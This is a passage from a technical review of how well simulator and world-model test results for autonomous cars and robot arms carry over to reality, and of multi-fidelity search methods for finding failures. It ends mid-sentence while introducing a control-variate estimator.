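The samples are small, and only the end-to-end system's five false alarms differ clearly from the real result (p = 0.008, Fisher's exact test). The same test gives a p-value of 0.08 for 0 failures in 8 runs against 4 in 8, and 0.10 for 0 in 3 against 3 in 3. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 16% to 84%, so mixed reality's exact match in that row is partly luck.

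The researchers looked for the causes by testing actuation and perception separately. For actuation, they sent the same recorded commands to the simulated car and the real one. On left turns, the simulated car's turning radius averaged about 1.0 m, compared with 1.8 m for the real car. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed this error because it used the real car.

To assess perception, the researchers compared images using structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical images. Simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, and mixed-reality images scored 0.93. The end-to-end system had learned from real images, and the researchers link its false alarms to the difference between those and the simulated images. Adding a real car did not help, because the system still saw simulated images. It failed all five vehicle-in-the-loop runs. In the second room, the real images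 were harder for the system than the simulated ones. The real background was new to the network, and the simulation probably did not reproduce what made it difficult.

The researchers could test the modular system more directly by bypassing its perception and giving the planner the true obstacle positions. In the hard scenario, the car then passed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones, which shows that perception had caused the real failures. The Fréchet distance between the simulated and real paths, roughly the largest gap between them when both are followed from start to finish, fell from 1.37 to 0.25 m.

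The researchers caution that the small car, the simple tracks and a simulator that is not fully photorealistic may have made the gap larger than it would be in industry. They expect similar problems with full-scale vehicles and better simulators, though of a different size.

### Why a realistic image is not enough

Few studies compare outcomes in this way. In their 2026 mapping, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 222 of the 235 studies (94%) report a procedure for validating a simulation or measuring the reality gap, but most of these procedures measure something other than the test's outcome.

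| What the studies measured | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour or path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics | 37 |
| Safety outcomes of any kind | 34 |
| Collision or crash rates | 26 |
| Pass/fail or disengagement rates | 8 |

A study can appear in several rows, and the last two rows are parts of the safety total. A disengagement is a moment when the automated system gives up control or a person takes over. The count of eight somewhat understates the evidence on verdicts, because a collision rate can also be turned into a verdict. Only 61 studies used measures from two or more of the four main groups, and three used all four. The mapping counts the measures researchers used, not their results, so nobody can calculate a transfer rate from it.

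A difference between simulated and real images changes a test's verdict only if it changes what the driving system detects, and that in turn changes the car's motion enough to move the result across the pass/fail threshold. Suppose a team adds realistic asphalt to its braking simulation. The images become much more like real ones, but the detector finds the pedestrian at the same moment as before, and the clearance stays at 1.8 m. Now suppose the simulated images match real ones almost everywhere but lack a small patch of glare in front of the pedestrian. The similarity score barely changes because it averages over the whole image. But if the glare makes the real detector react 0.3 seconds later, the car can pass in simulation and fail the real test.

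Making only part of a simulated image more realistic can reduce agreement between simulated and real results. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SIMPLER, a set of simulated versions of real robot test benches. In one experiment, three robot-control programs opened and closed a drawer while the researchers varied which parts of the simulated image matched the real scene.

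| Parts matched to the real scene | Gap between simulated and real success rates |
|---|---|
| None | 27 percentage points |
| Drawer and robot arm | 33 |
| Background | 20 |
| Background and drawer | 25 |
| Background, drawer and robot arm | 14 |

Matching the drawer and arm but not the background made the gap larger than matching nothing, although that version would have looked like an improvement to anyone who checked only the drawer and arm. The researchers suspect that inconsistencies between parts of the scene disturb the programs.

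The 2026 mapping calls for sets of paired simulated and physical runs that report both kinds of disagreement and separate routine cases from cases near the threshold. It also cautions that agreement between simulators, which Sorokin and colleagues measure, does not establish agreement with physical results. *SimVerity* (2026) measures whether a simulated pass becomes an observed failure in deployment, which is the kind of measure needed, though it does so for simulated agents.

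### Artificial rain on a real sensor

Physical tests can also misrepresent the conditions they are meant to reproduce. Some proving grounds spray water over a track to imitate rain. Testers usually describe this rain by its nominal intensity, the millimetres per hour that the equipment is set to deliver, but the real amount can be quite different. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements from one outdoor facility where a setting of 50 mm/h delivered about 31 mm/h.

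They then measured one setting, "drizzle", at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres under three nozzles. The average intensity along six possible test paths ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm/h. The artificial rain also had too many small, slow drops compared with natural rain, which was recorded in more than 10,000 one-minute samples.

The researchers placed a dummy 20 metres from a laser scanner. They recorded how many points the scanner detected on the dummy and how strongly the dummy reflected the laser, and compared the results with 728 samples from natural rain. Two paths had an intensity equivalent to about 13 mm/h of natural rain, but their drops were the least realistic, and the scanner readings were near or below the bottom of the natural range. On the path with the most realistic drops, the scanner detected clearly more points on the dummy than it does in natural rain.

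Neither the right intensity nor realistic drops was therefore enough to reproduce rain's effect on the sensor. The two paths that Xia and colleagues recommend scored 0.43 and 0.46 for drop realism, compared with 0.69 for the best path, but their intensity was steadier and their scanner readings were closer to the natural range. The experiment used one rain setting and one kind of sensor. It included no driving, so it does not show whether these differences would change the verdict of a braking test.

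A team testing braking on a wet track should record the sensor's readings of the dummy as well as the rain setting. If the readings differ from its readings in natural rain of the same intensity, the team is testing the car in conditions it may never encounter on the road.

### Correct rankings and correct success rates

Researchers who work on robot arms often compare success rates directly. A policy is the program that chooses the robot's next movement, and its success rate is the share of attempts in which it completes the task. Simulated results can match real ones on which policy is better, on how often each one succeeds, or on both. The invented example below shows the difference.

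| | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 95% | 78% |
| Policy B | 60% | 88% | 54% |
| Policy C | 55% | 84% | 58% |
| Pearson correlation (*r*) | | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Spearman rank correlation (ρ) | | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | | 0 | 0.033 |
| Average error in success rate | | 24 points | 4 points |

Simulator X is better for choosing between versions because it ranks the policies perfectly, and it has the higher correlation on both measures. But Simulator Y is better for approving a release. If a policy needs a success rate of 75% for release, all three pass in X, although only A is good enough. Y gets the order of B and C wrong, but only A meets the threshold in Y.

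Pearson's *r* measures how closely the two sets of success rates follow a straight line, so adding the same error to every simulated rate leaves it unchanged. Spearman's ρ uses only the order. Li and colleagues introduced the mean maximum rank violation because ρ treats a confusion between two nearly equal policies as seriously as one between a good policy and a bad one. For *N* policies with real success rates *R*, it is

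(1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ|,

where the maximum for each policy *i* includes only the policies *j* that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to *i*. In the example, Y swaps B and C, whose real rates differ by 0.05. The largest violations are 0 for A and 0.05 for each of the others, and their average is 0.033.

SIMPLER, which was built to rank policies, had an average *r* of 0.92 and an average rank violation of 0.056 across three tasks and six policies. A common alternative, measuring how well each policy predicts the movements in recorded demonstrations, did worse, with averages of 0.31 and 0.375. SIMPLER also predicted some effects of changed conditions. New plain table colours lowered success by 4% on the real robot and 2% in simulation, and new patterned tables lowered it by 25% and 24%.

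A test that ranks one set of policies well may not rank a new set well. *AutoEval* (2025) retested SIMPLER and found that its reliability depended on the policy. One newer policy did very poorly at putting a toy aubergine in a simulated sink but succeeded often on the real robot, so a team that relied on the simulator would have discarded it. *AutoEval* instead automates the real tests, which cuts the human time they need by more than 99%.

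Many evaluations from 2026 replace the hand-built simulator with a learned world model, a neural network that predicts the next camera images from the previous ones and the robot's action. The policy sees the predicted images, chooses another action, and the cycle repeats. Several of these models rank policies well against real robots:

- *RoboWorld* (2026) compared eight policies with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real-robot trials, and reached an *r* of 0.989 and a ρ of 0.970. The simulated trials took 100 hours of computing on H100 GPUs.
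- *PlayWorld* (2026) reached an *r* of 0.88, with 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy.
- *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations on four tasks, but slightly higher scores in simulation than in reality.
- *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both of the world models it tested tended to make tasks easier than they really were, though it had only five real runs per task and policy.

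The optimism may arise because training videos often show mostly successful attempts, so a model may still predict success when a policy does something wrong. *DreamTrue* (2026) observed world models that showed completed tasks after failed grasps. Its own model reduced the average error in estimated success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two other world models overestimated weak policies most, which made the gaps between policies look smaller than they were.

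World models can also underestimate success rates. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight policies, each in 300 runs. Its own model ranked all of them correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points. A public video model adapted to the same task had an *r* of 0.91 but underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. Their true success rates were 79%, 82% and 85%, while the model's estimates were about 67%, 69% and 67%. Anyone using those estimates with a 75% minimum for release would have rejected all three policies and ranked the best one last among them.

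These last three papers used a conventional simulator as the reference, so any difference between that simulator and a real robot comes on top of the errors they report.

Small samples make all of these measures less certain. If a policy succeeds in 10 of 20 real runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, so the ranking from real runs may itself be wrong. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) notes that *r* is unstable when policies have similar real success rates. Rank measures are unstable when there are few policies. *H2RBench* (2026) has only four methods per task, so it combines four tasks into 16 method–task pairs. Combining tasks gives a steadier number, but it can make a simulator look better than it is. If some tasks are much harder than others, a simulator that reproduces only those differences in difficulty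 will show a high correlation, even if its results don't distinguish between the methods.

### What predicts whether a result carries over

Whether results carry over depends heavily on the component under test. In the small-car laboratory, perception explained the failures that simulation missed, but an experiment with a full-size car points to the vehicle instead. Beck, Huff and Chakraborty (2024), in *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities*, put a Toyota RAV4 on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, controlled the car using simulated camera images. For comparison, they ran the same software with a simulated car.

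In one test, the car approached a stopped vehicle at a set speed of 48 km/h. Many runs with the real car ended in a collision or near-collision, while the software-only runs showed little sign of danger. Both kinds of run used images from the same simulator, so the difference must come from the vehicle, its controls or their delays. The simulated car responded much more sharply to commands than the real one.

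A team can find which components affect its test results by replacing one at a time, as the laboratory researchers did when they supplied true obstacle positions. If a replacement changes the result, the lightweight test has to represent that component well.

Some measurements of a single component carry over better than others. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared simulated and real stunt turns. The real car reached 5.6 m/s and the simulated one 12.8 m/s. Geometric measures of the turn carried over directly, but rates such as turning speed carried over only after the researchers adjusted for the car's speed. Peak sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times too high in simulation, while the car's roll was about a tenth of the real value. Stronger sideways acceleration makes a real car roll more, so these two simulated values could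 not both be right.

Results are also more likely to carry over when a case is far from the pass/fail boundary. In the small-car study, all kinds of test agreed in the easy scenario, but some disagreed in the hard one for both driving systems. An overall agreement rate therefore depends heavily on the share of close cases, and a team should not apply a published rate to its own tests unless it knows that share.

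Feedback over time can shrink an error or make it grow. Steering corrections limited the effect of the small simulated car's overly sharp turns once the obstacle positions were right, as in the Graz lane-keeping study. But a controller cannot correct for an obstacle it does not know about. Errors are especially likely to grow in world models, because each predicted image becomes part of the input for the next prediction. If a model has a 0.5% chance of a serious mistake at each step, 63% of 200-step runs will contain at least one. *GroundedDream* points out that a low error per step does not guarantee that a model ranks policies correctly.

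Tests without feedback can still be useful if they measure the right thing. *AutoEval* found that a policy's error in predicting recorded movements was a poor guide to real performance, and even correlated negatively with it. Beck and colleagues had more success with a measure closely tied to braking. They moved the simulated car along fixed paths and recorded how much openpilot overestimated the distance to the vehicle ahead. Across nine combinations of weather, light and vehicle type, larger average overestimates went with shorter minimum times to collision on the dynamometer (a correlation of −0.90).

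This let them try many more conditions than they could run with the real car, including 333 positions of the sun. Sun from behind and to the right, which cast shadows from roadside pillars, was more of a problem than glare from straight ahead. They estimated that the real car would start to crash once the simulator's fog setting passed about 60%. They did not repeat these cases on the dynamometer, where a few runs with heavy fog and pillar shadows would have tested both predictions.

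## Searching for failures with simulators of different fidelity

A search uses the results of completed runs to choose the next one, so it can find rare failures in far fewer runs than an even spread of tests. It is also sensitive to simulator errors, because one wrong result can influence many later choices. Several methods therefore do much of the searching in a low-fidelity simulator and use a high-fidelity one to correct its errors. They differ mainly in how they decide which simulator to run.

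### Why a search finds rare failures sooner

A search needs a score that shows how close a passing run came to failing. In the braking example, this score is the clearance, so a run that passes with 1.2 m to spare is a more promising starting point than one that passes with 4 m.

Random sampling needs about three million runs to find the block of failures that spans a tenth of the range of each of the six factors. A simple search could instead run 60 well-spread cases, find the one with the lowest clearance, halve the range of every factor around it, and repeat. In the fourth round, which brings the total to 240 runs, each factor covers an eighth of its original range. If this smaller region contains the whole block, failures fill 0.8⁶, or 26%, of it, and that round's 60 runs will almost certainly hit several.

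This works only if the clearance falls steadily towards the failures. With the earlier coding error, which makes the car fail only between 41 and 44 km/h, nearby results show no sign of the failure, and the search does no better than random sampling. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends evenly spread tests as a fallback when nobody knows where the failures are. A team can start its search with a Latin hypercube for the same reason, and keep a share of the runs random throughout.

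Near misses often indicate where to look for failures. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) predicted where a simulated car might be a moment later, used the predictions to identify near misses, and then tried small changes to those scenarios. Their method exposed 129% more failures than a random approach and was about 2.5 times faster.

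### How a cheap simulator misleads a search

A search for the lowest clearance tends to find conditions where the simulator most underestimates clearance. Suppose the lightweight model assumes too little grip on wet roads and omits the camera's late detection at dusk. The search soon concentrates on wet roads and produces hundreds of false alarms. It does almost no runs at dusk, because dusk looks harmless in the model. A grid with five light levels would have done a fifth of its runs at dusk, and rerunning some of those in a high-fidelity simulator could have exposed the late detection.

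Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, therefore treat cheap results as informative but biased. Their method works in rounds:

1. Pick candidate scenarios that differ from those already tested on the target, which is the expensive system.
2. Predict how badly the target would do in each, using a surrogate model fitted to earlier target results and cheap runs of similar scenarios.
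3. Divide the predicted failures into groups and test one scenario from each group on the target.
4. Refit the surrogate model and repeat.

The grouping stops the method from using its limited tests on near-copies of one failure. With the same number of target tests, the method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods in experiments that included driving, a robot arm and a four-legged robot.

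### Adaptive stress testing and the backward algorithm

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to make a system fail. A second program, the adversary, controls the surroundings. At a pedestrian crossing, it might choose the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors at every time step. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries many sequences of actions and comes to favour those that earn high scores. Each time step earns:

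- log *P*(*a* | *s*) while the run continues, where *P* is the probability of action *a* in situation *s*
- 0 when the system fails
- −∞, or in practice a very large penalty, if time runs out without a failure.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable failure has the highest total. A crash that needs one sudden movement with a probability of 0.01 scores ln 0.01, or −4.6, while one that needs ten movements with a probability of 0.5 each scores 10 × ln 0.5, or −6.9. All else equal, the adversary learns to choose the single sudden movement.

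*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the method for use with ships, and cites a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system as a notable earlier application. The adversary can need thousands of attempts, which is a problem when each one runs in a detailed simulator. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, reduced the number with the backward algorithm:

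1. Run adaptive stress testing in the cheap simulator until it finds a failure.
2. Replay the same sequence of actions in the detailed simulator.
3. Restart the detailed simulation from a point near the end of that sequence, and train the adversary from there until it causes a failure.
4. Move the starting point earlier and train again, until the adversary can cause a failure from the beginning.
5. Reject the sequence as a false alarm if five starting points in a row produce no failure.

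Starting near the end of the sequence makes the task easier because the car is already close to the pedestrian and the adversary has few decisions left. The adversary can also depart from the sequence found in the low-fidelity simulator, so it can find a slightly different failure that does occur in the detailed one. Rejecting many of the false alarms takes little compute because the early training runs are short.

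The researchers tested this on a car that approaches a crossing at 40 km/h and brakes according to a simple formula. They created four pairs of simulators and counted the simulation steps before the first failure.

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Detailed steps, direct search | Detailed steps, backward algorithm | Cheap steps beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 44,800 | 19,760 | 25,600 |
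| Positions and speeds rounded to one decimal | 46,800 | 13,320 | 57,200 |
| No filter to smooth the pedestrian's measured position | 44,800 | 18,600 | 112,000 |
| No laser-scanner simulation | 135,000 | 6,330 | 100,000 |

The time saved depends on how much slower the high-fidelity simulator is. Without the smoothing filter, the method ran 112,000 low-fidelity steps to save 26,200 high-fidelity ones, so it saves time only if a high-fidelity step takes more than 4.3 times as long as a low-fidelity one. In the laser-scanner case, it would save time even if both kinds of step took equally long.

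Starting with the adversary trained in the low-fidelity simulator further reduced the number of steps needed in the high-fidelity simulator, to 2,750 in the case without the filter. In some other trials, this adversary found no failures, but a new one did. Koren and colleagues recommend trying the trained adversary first and starting from scratch if it finds none.

They also ran the method on DriveSim, an industrial simulator from Nvidia. The method found a failure after 4,060 detailed steps, which took ten hours. At that speed, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take more than four and a half days. They did not run a direct search on DriveSim, so the actual time saved is unknown.

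The method is biased towards failures that resemble those in the low-fidelity simulator. If glare blinds the real detector but the low-fidelity simulator doesn't model glare, the backward algorithm has no failure sequence to start from. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that this bias could hide some failures, and that the method does not estimate the total probability of failure. They tested only a braking formula, so it is unclear how well the method works on cars with learned components.

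### Passing information back to the cheap simulator

The backward algorithm passes information only from the low-fidelity simulator to the high-fidelity one, so the low-fidelity search can keep producing a type of failure even after high-fidelity runs show that the whole type is a false alarm. *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Beard and Baheri, 2022) addresses this problem by passing information in both directions.

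Their algorithm also trains an adversary, and counts how often the adversary has tried each action in each situation. Once it has enough samples of an action in a situation, it treats the result as known. In their experiment, it switched to the high-fidelity simulator after ten known results in a row. It returned to the low-fidelity simulator after five unknown results in a row, provided that the result was also unknown in the low-fidelity simulator. It replaced low-fidelity estimates with high-fidelity ones wherever the latter were reliable, so the low-fidelity search stopped pursuing failures that the high-fidelity simulator had ruled out.

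The algorithm also penalises repetition. Once the adversary has fully learned one sequence, the algorithm lowers the reward for that sequence's most important step, which makes the adversary more likely to try other sequences that lead to failure. The strongest version of this penalty increased the number of failures found by up to about 15%.

The experiment used a four-by-four grid, where the adversary tried to intercept or block another agent on its way to a goal. Only the detailed simulator modelled the effect of puddles, in which a move succeeded 20% of the time. Early in the search, the method found up to six times as many failures per sample as a search that used only the detailed simulator, but this advantage disappeared once both had learned the grid.

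Two agents on 16 cells can form only 256 combinations of positions, and the method needs a separate estimate for every situation and action. A car's speed and position vary continuously, so a team would have to divide them into steps or replace this part of the method. The experiment supports the idea of correcting the low-fidelity simulator during a search, but gives little evidence of how much this would save on a driving system.

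### Weighing information against cost

Bayesian optimisation suits tests that take so much time or money that a team can run only dozens or hundreds of them. It fits a surrogate model, often a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For each untested combination of conditions, a Gaussian process gives a predicted clearance and an uncertainty, which is generally larger for combinations far from those already tested. The next run tests a combination with a low predicted clearance, a high uncertainty or some of both.

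Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, extended this to several simulators. They linked a detailed simulator to a cheaper one with the equation

ρ_detailed(*e*) = η × ρ_cheap(*e*) + gap(*e*)

Here *e* is a combination of conditions, and ρ is the margin by which the system meets its safety requirement, such as the clearance minus one metre. The constant η scales the low-fidelity result, and the gap is a second Gaussian process that can vary with the conditions. If η is 0.9 and the gap at dusk is −0.3 m, a low-fidelity margin of 0.5 m gives a predicted high-fidelity margin of 0.15 m.

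At each step, the method considers every combination of conditions in every simulator. It chooses the run with the highest value of

(expected information about the worst case) / (cost of the run)

If a low-fidelity run takes one second and a high-fidelity run takes 120, the method selects the high-fidelity run only when its expected information gain is more than 120 times as large. At first, when little is known, the method usually selects low-fidelity runs. After many of them, another adds almost no information, because it cannot reduce the uncertainty about how the two simulators differ. The method then selects a high-fidelity run.

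The researchers chose the costs of 1 and 5 in the 2022 experiments by hand. In a longer study, *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024), Shahrooei and colleagues derived the costs from measurements on five simulated tasks. The combined search cut the cost per confirmed failure by 3% to 70% compared with Bayesian optimisation in the detailed simulator alone. Adding a third simulator of intermediate fidelity increased the saving in some tasks and reduced it in others.

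The researchers calculated these percentages by multiplying each ratio of running times by a measure of how similar the simulators' results were, so they don't measure time savings alone. The levels of fidelity were also somewhat artificial. In a highway task, for example, the detailed version had 25 other cars and the less detailed one had 23. For the same number of runs, searching with only the detailed simulator found more real failures than the combined search in four of the five tasks, so the combined search's advantage came from its faster runs.

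Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, applied the approach to driving with a tool called MFBO-Drive. Its levels of fidelity are four rates at which one simulator updates the world, from 10 to 60 times per simulated second. A run at the highest rate costs six times as much as one at the lowest. The tool uses a simpler rule than dividing information by cost:

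1. Choose the scenario that looks most promising at the highest rate, based on its predicted score and uncertainty.
2. Predict its score at every rate.
3. Run it at the lowest rate whose predicted score is close enough to the one for the highest rate.
4. Force at least 10% of runs to use the highest rate, so that the surrogate model does not come to depend on cheap results.

Each scenario needed 461 numbers to describe the road and traffic. A Gaussian process failed completely with so many inputs, so the researchers replaced it with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A team with only six factors could still use a Gaussian process.

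For the main experiment, the researchers ran 100,000 scenarios at the highest rate to find the true worst case. They then gave each search method a budget equal to 100 runs at that rate and repeated the comparison 50 times. MFBO-Drive did 16.8% better than Bayesian optimisation at the highest rate alone, and 36.7% better than random search. These percentages compare how close each method came to the worst case over the whole search, so finding a bad scenario early counts for more.

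MFBO-Drive was significantly ahead of full-rate Bayesian optimisation after a sixth of the budget, but not after a third or at the end. It is therefore most useful to a team that can run only a few dozen detailed simulations. Lowering the update rate was a mild simplification, since 92.5% of a sample of 1,000 scenarios kept nearly the same score when the rate changed. The experiment does not show how the method would perform with a low-fidelity simulator that leaves out the sensors.

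### Learning which details to switch off

Detailed simulators often have many settings, and an engineer may not know which ones matter. In *SAVME*, Schlichting, Boord and colleagues (2023) developed a method that learns which settings need little computation and which scenarios are prone to failure at the same time. They used a commercial driving simulator with 16 settings, including the update rate, shadows, viewing distance and laser reflections.

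During training, the method runs each scenario twice, once in full detail and once with a trial group of simulator settings. It raises a setting's score when both runs give the same pass or fail result and the less detailed run takes less than a chosen fraction of the other's time. It raises the score of a scenario value, such as a high speed, when the detailed run fails. The method tries values with high scores more often but continues to explore the others.

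With a time limit of 30% of the detailed run, the trained method found failures 18 times as fast as random scenarios in the detailed simulator. About 74% of its runs were failures that both versions of the simulator detected, compared with 17% for random scenarios, and each run took about a quarter of the time. Choosing better scenarios and using faster settings each contributed a factor of about four. A search in the detailed simulator would be a harder baseline than random scenarios, because it would also choose better scenarios.

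The time limit strongly affected the speedup, which was only about 8 with a 20% limit and about 9 with a 40% limit. Even with the double runs during training, the method overtook random testing after 50 to 80 minutes. In two new types of scenario, the method found 50% to 100% more failures with the learned settings than when it learned settings from scratch.

Schlichting and colleagues assume that each setting affects the result independently, which they acknowledge may be too simple. For example, switching off shadows might be harmless when the light is bright and the update rate is high, but not when the light is dim and the update rate is low. The team should therefore test the final settings together before relying on them.

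### Predicting when two simulators will agree

A surrogate-assisted search saves time by skipping runs of the detailed simulator whose results it can predict. It fits a surrogate model to results from earlier runs and calculates a range for each new prediction. If the whole range is on one side of the pass threshold, the search accepts the predicted verdict. Otherwise it runs the detailed simulator. This is difficult because the surrogate has to learn how the whole driving system behaves.

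SimFusion, the method by Sorokin and colleagues, has to learn only whether a cheap simulator and a detailed one will give the same verdict. It begins with paired runs:

1. Run a sample of scenarios in both simulators and label each pair "agree" or "disagree".
2. Train a classifier to estimate the probability of agreement from the scenario's factors, such as the speeds of the car and the pedestrian.
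3. Choose a threshold for trusting the cheap simulator. The researchers used 0.8.

The search then evolves a population of 10 to 20 scenarios. It starts with a Latin hypercube, selects scenarios that came close to failure, combines their factor values and makes small random changes. It runs each new scenario in the low-fidelity simulator if the estimated probability of agreement is above 0.8, and otherwise in the high-fidelity one. It uses the results to choose which scenarios to keep for the next round.

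The study tested two driving systems. Autoware Mini had to brake for a pedestrian and respond to a car cutting in. FrenetiX, a motion planner, had to change lanes on a highway. Across 592 paired scenarios, the simulators agreed in 78.5% of cases for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Most of these agreements were passes, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios.

The researchers ran each search method in six timed campaigns per scenario and used the detailed simulator to confirm the failures it found. The table gives the average number of confirmed failures per campaign, followed by the number of cases the search evaluated.

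| Scenario and time limit | Cheap only | Detailed only | Surrogate-assisted | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking, 3 hours | 17 of 663 | 76 of 360 | 164 of 310 | 247 of 410 |
| Cut-in, 2.5 hours | 0 of 613 | 129 of 320 | 88 of 825 | 177 of 305 |
| Highway lane change, 6 hours | 6 of 273 | 16 of 70 | 37 of 267 | 44 of 118 |

SimFusion found the most failures in all three scenarios, on average about 2.1 times as many as search using only the detailed simulator. In the highway scenario, a run also counted as a failure if the car stopped more than two metres from its goal, so that count does not measure safety alone.

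Searching with only low-fidelity simulators gave poor results partly because they were just 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the high-fidelity ones. In the braking scenario, the low-fidelity search therefore evaluated 663 cases against 360. Simulators 120 times as fast could have covered far more conditions. Extra speed might not have helped in the cut-in scenario, though, where six low-fidelity campaigns evaluated about 3,700 cases and found no confirmed failures.

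SimFusion found 37% more failures there than the detailed search while evaluating slightly fewer cases, so speed cannot explain its lead there either. The researchers suggest that each simulator guides the search differently, so a mixture can find failures that one simulator alone would miss.

This is supported by a further experiment that replaced SimFusion's classifier with a random choice of simulator. SimFusion found only 17% more failures than the random version for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX. On the highway, that implies about 36 failures per campaign with random choice, compared with 16 when using only the detailed simulator and 44 with SimFusion. The paper attributes the improvement to the learned classifier, but by this calculation roughly 70% of the highway gain came from mixing the simulators, even at random. A team without paired data could try a random mixture first.

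SimFusion also found a wider variety of failures. The researchers grouped the failures from all four methods by similarity in speed, distance and braking. In the braking scenario, SimFusion found failures in 94% of the groups, compared with 60% for detailed-only search and 11% for surrogate-assisted search. Surrogate-assisted search found more than twice as many failures as detailed-only search, but most must have been variations on a few problems. The percentages count only groups that at least one method found, so a method could score 100% and still miss other kinds of failure.

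### What the combined search missed and what it cost

The classifier sometimes chose the low-fidelity simulator for cases where that simulator missed a failure. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of the low-fidelity passes in the high-fidelity simulator, 20% failed in the braking scenario and 16% failed in the highway scenario. Each braking campaign ran about 170 cases in the low-fidelity simulator. If nearly all of them passed, each campaign missed about 30 failures in addition to the 247 it found.

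A higher threshold would send more cases to the detailed simulator and should reduce these misses, but would mean fewer runs. In the braking scenario, the classifier also recognised only 72% of the agreements in a small sample from the search, compared with 97% in the paired data used for its original evaluation. An evolving search keeps moving towards unusual scenarios, so a team should check the classifier on cases from the search.

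Collecting the paired data for one case study took 7.4 hours, more than twice as long as a three-hour braking campaign. Spread over six campaigns, this time raised the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds. If the team had run only one campaign, the average would have been about 152 seconds, slightly longer than the 142 seconds needed when searching with the detailed simulator alone. Collecting the data is therefore worthwhile only if the team will reuse the classifier. A software update could change where the simulators agree, and the team would then need new pairs.

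The 31% reduction in detailed runs that Sorokin and colleagues report across the three scenarios is also somewhat too high. In the braking scenario, they count 1,447 detailed runs for SimFusion over six campaigns, but 1,481 confirmed failures. Some of those failures must have come from the low-fidelity simulator and needed a later detailed run that the count leaves out. The times per failure also leave out these confirmation runs.

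All of these results use a detailed simulator as the reference, and only one pair of simulators for each driving system. Agreement with real driving, or between other simulators, may be quite different.

### Using the results of a search

A team should confirm every failure found in a low-fidelity simulator with a higher-fidelity test before engineers change the software. If there are hundreds, it can group similar ones and start with one from each group. When a failure does not recur, it is worth trying a few nearby variations before dismissing it. Koren and colleagues' adversary often had to vary a failure to reproduce it, because the failure can happen at a slightly different moment or speed in the high-fidelity simulator.

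The team should also take a random sample of the cases that passed in the low-fidelity simulator, including those that passed comfortably, and rerun them in the detailed one. A small sample is enough to expose a problem as large as the one in SimFusion's braking scenario. If 20% of passes are really failures, 20 random reruns have a 99% chance of finding at least one. At 30 seconds each, the reruns take ten minutes. If the sample contains missed failures, the team should look for what they have in common and send similar cases to the detailed simulator.

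The share of failures among the cases a search evaluates depends on how the search chooses those cases, so it should not be used as a failure rate. In the braking scenario, this share was 3% for search using only the low-fidelity simulator, 21% for search using only the high-fidelity simulator, 53% for surrogate-assisted search and 60% for SimFusion, even though the car and the range of conditions were the same each time. None of these percentages measures how often the car would fail on real roads.

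To estimate a failure rate from a search, the team has to weight each result by how likely the search was to select that case. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024) builds this weighting into the search. In a synthetic test where 0.5% of cases failed, its method estimated the failure rate and found more of the failures than the alternatives did.

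## Estimating a failure rate from many cheap runs and a few costly ones

A lightweight model can give a very precise estimate of its own failure rate, but a release decision depends on the real car's failure rate. Suppose the model fails in 0.5% of crossings and the car fails in 1%. The team runs the model on 100,000 random crossings, with each condition as common as it is on the road. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.46% to 0.54%, which excludes the car's rate. A million runs would narrow the interval to about 0.49% to 0.51%, but the estimate would still be about half the car's rate, because the interval accounts only for random variation between runs and not for the difference between the model and the car.

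One failure in 100 live tests, by contrast, gives an interval from 0.03% to 5.4%, which contains the true rate but is too wide to be useful. Iyanda and Arief (2026) calculate in *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* that estimating a failure rate *p* to within 10% of its true value takes about 400/*p* runs. For a rate of 1%, that is 40,000 runs, or more than two years on the track.

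Testers can combine the two kinds of test, using the live tests to remove the model's bias and the many model runs to reduce the random error.

### The control-variate estimator

A control variate is a second quantity that varies together with the one of interest and is easier to average. Here it is the lightweight model's result. The team draws *n* random crossings from the conditions of use and runs each one both live and in the model. It then draws *N* more crossings and runs them only in the model. The estimated failure rate is

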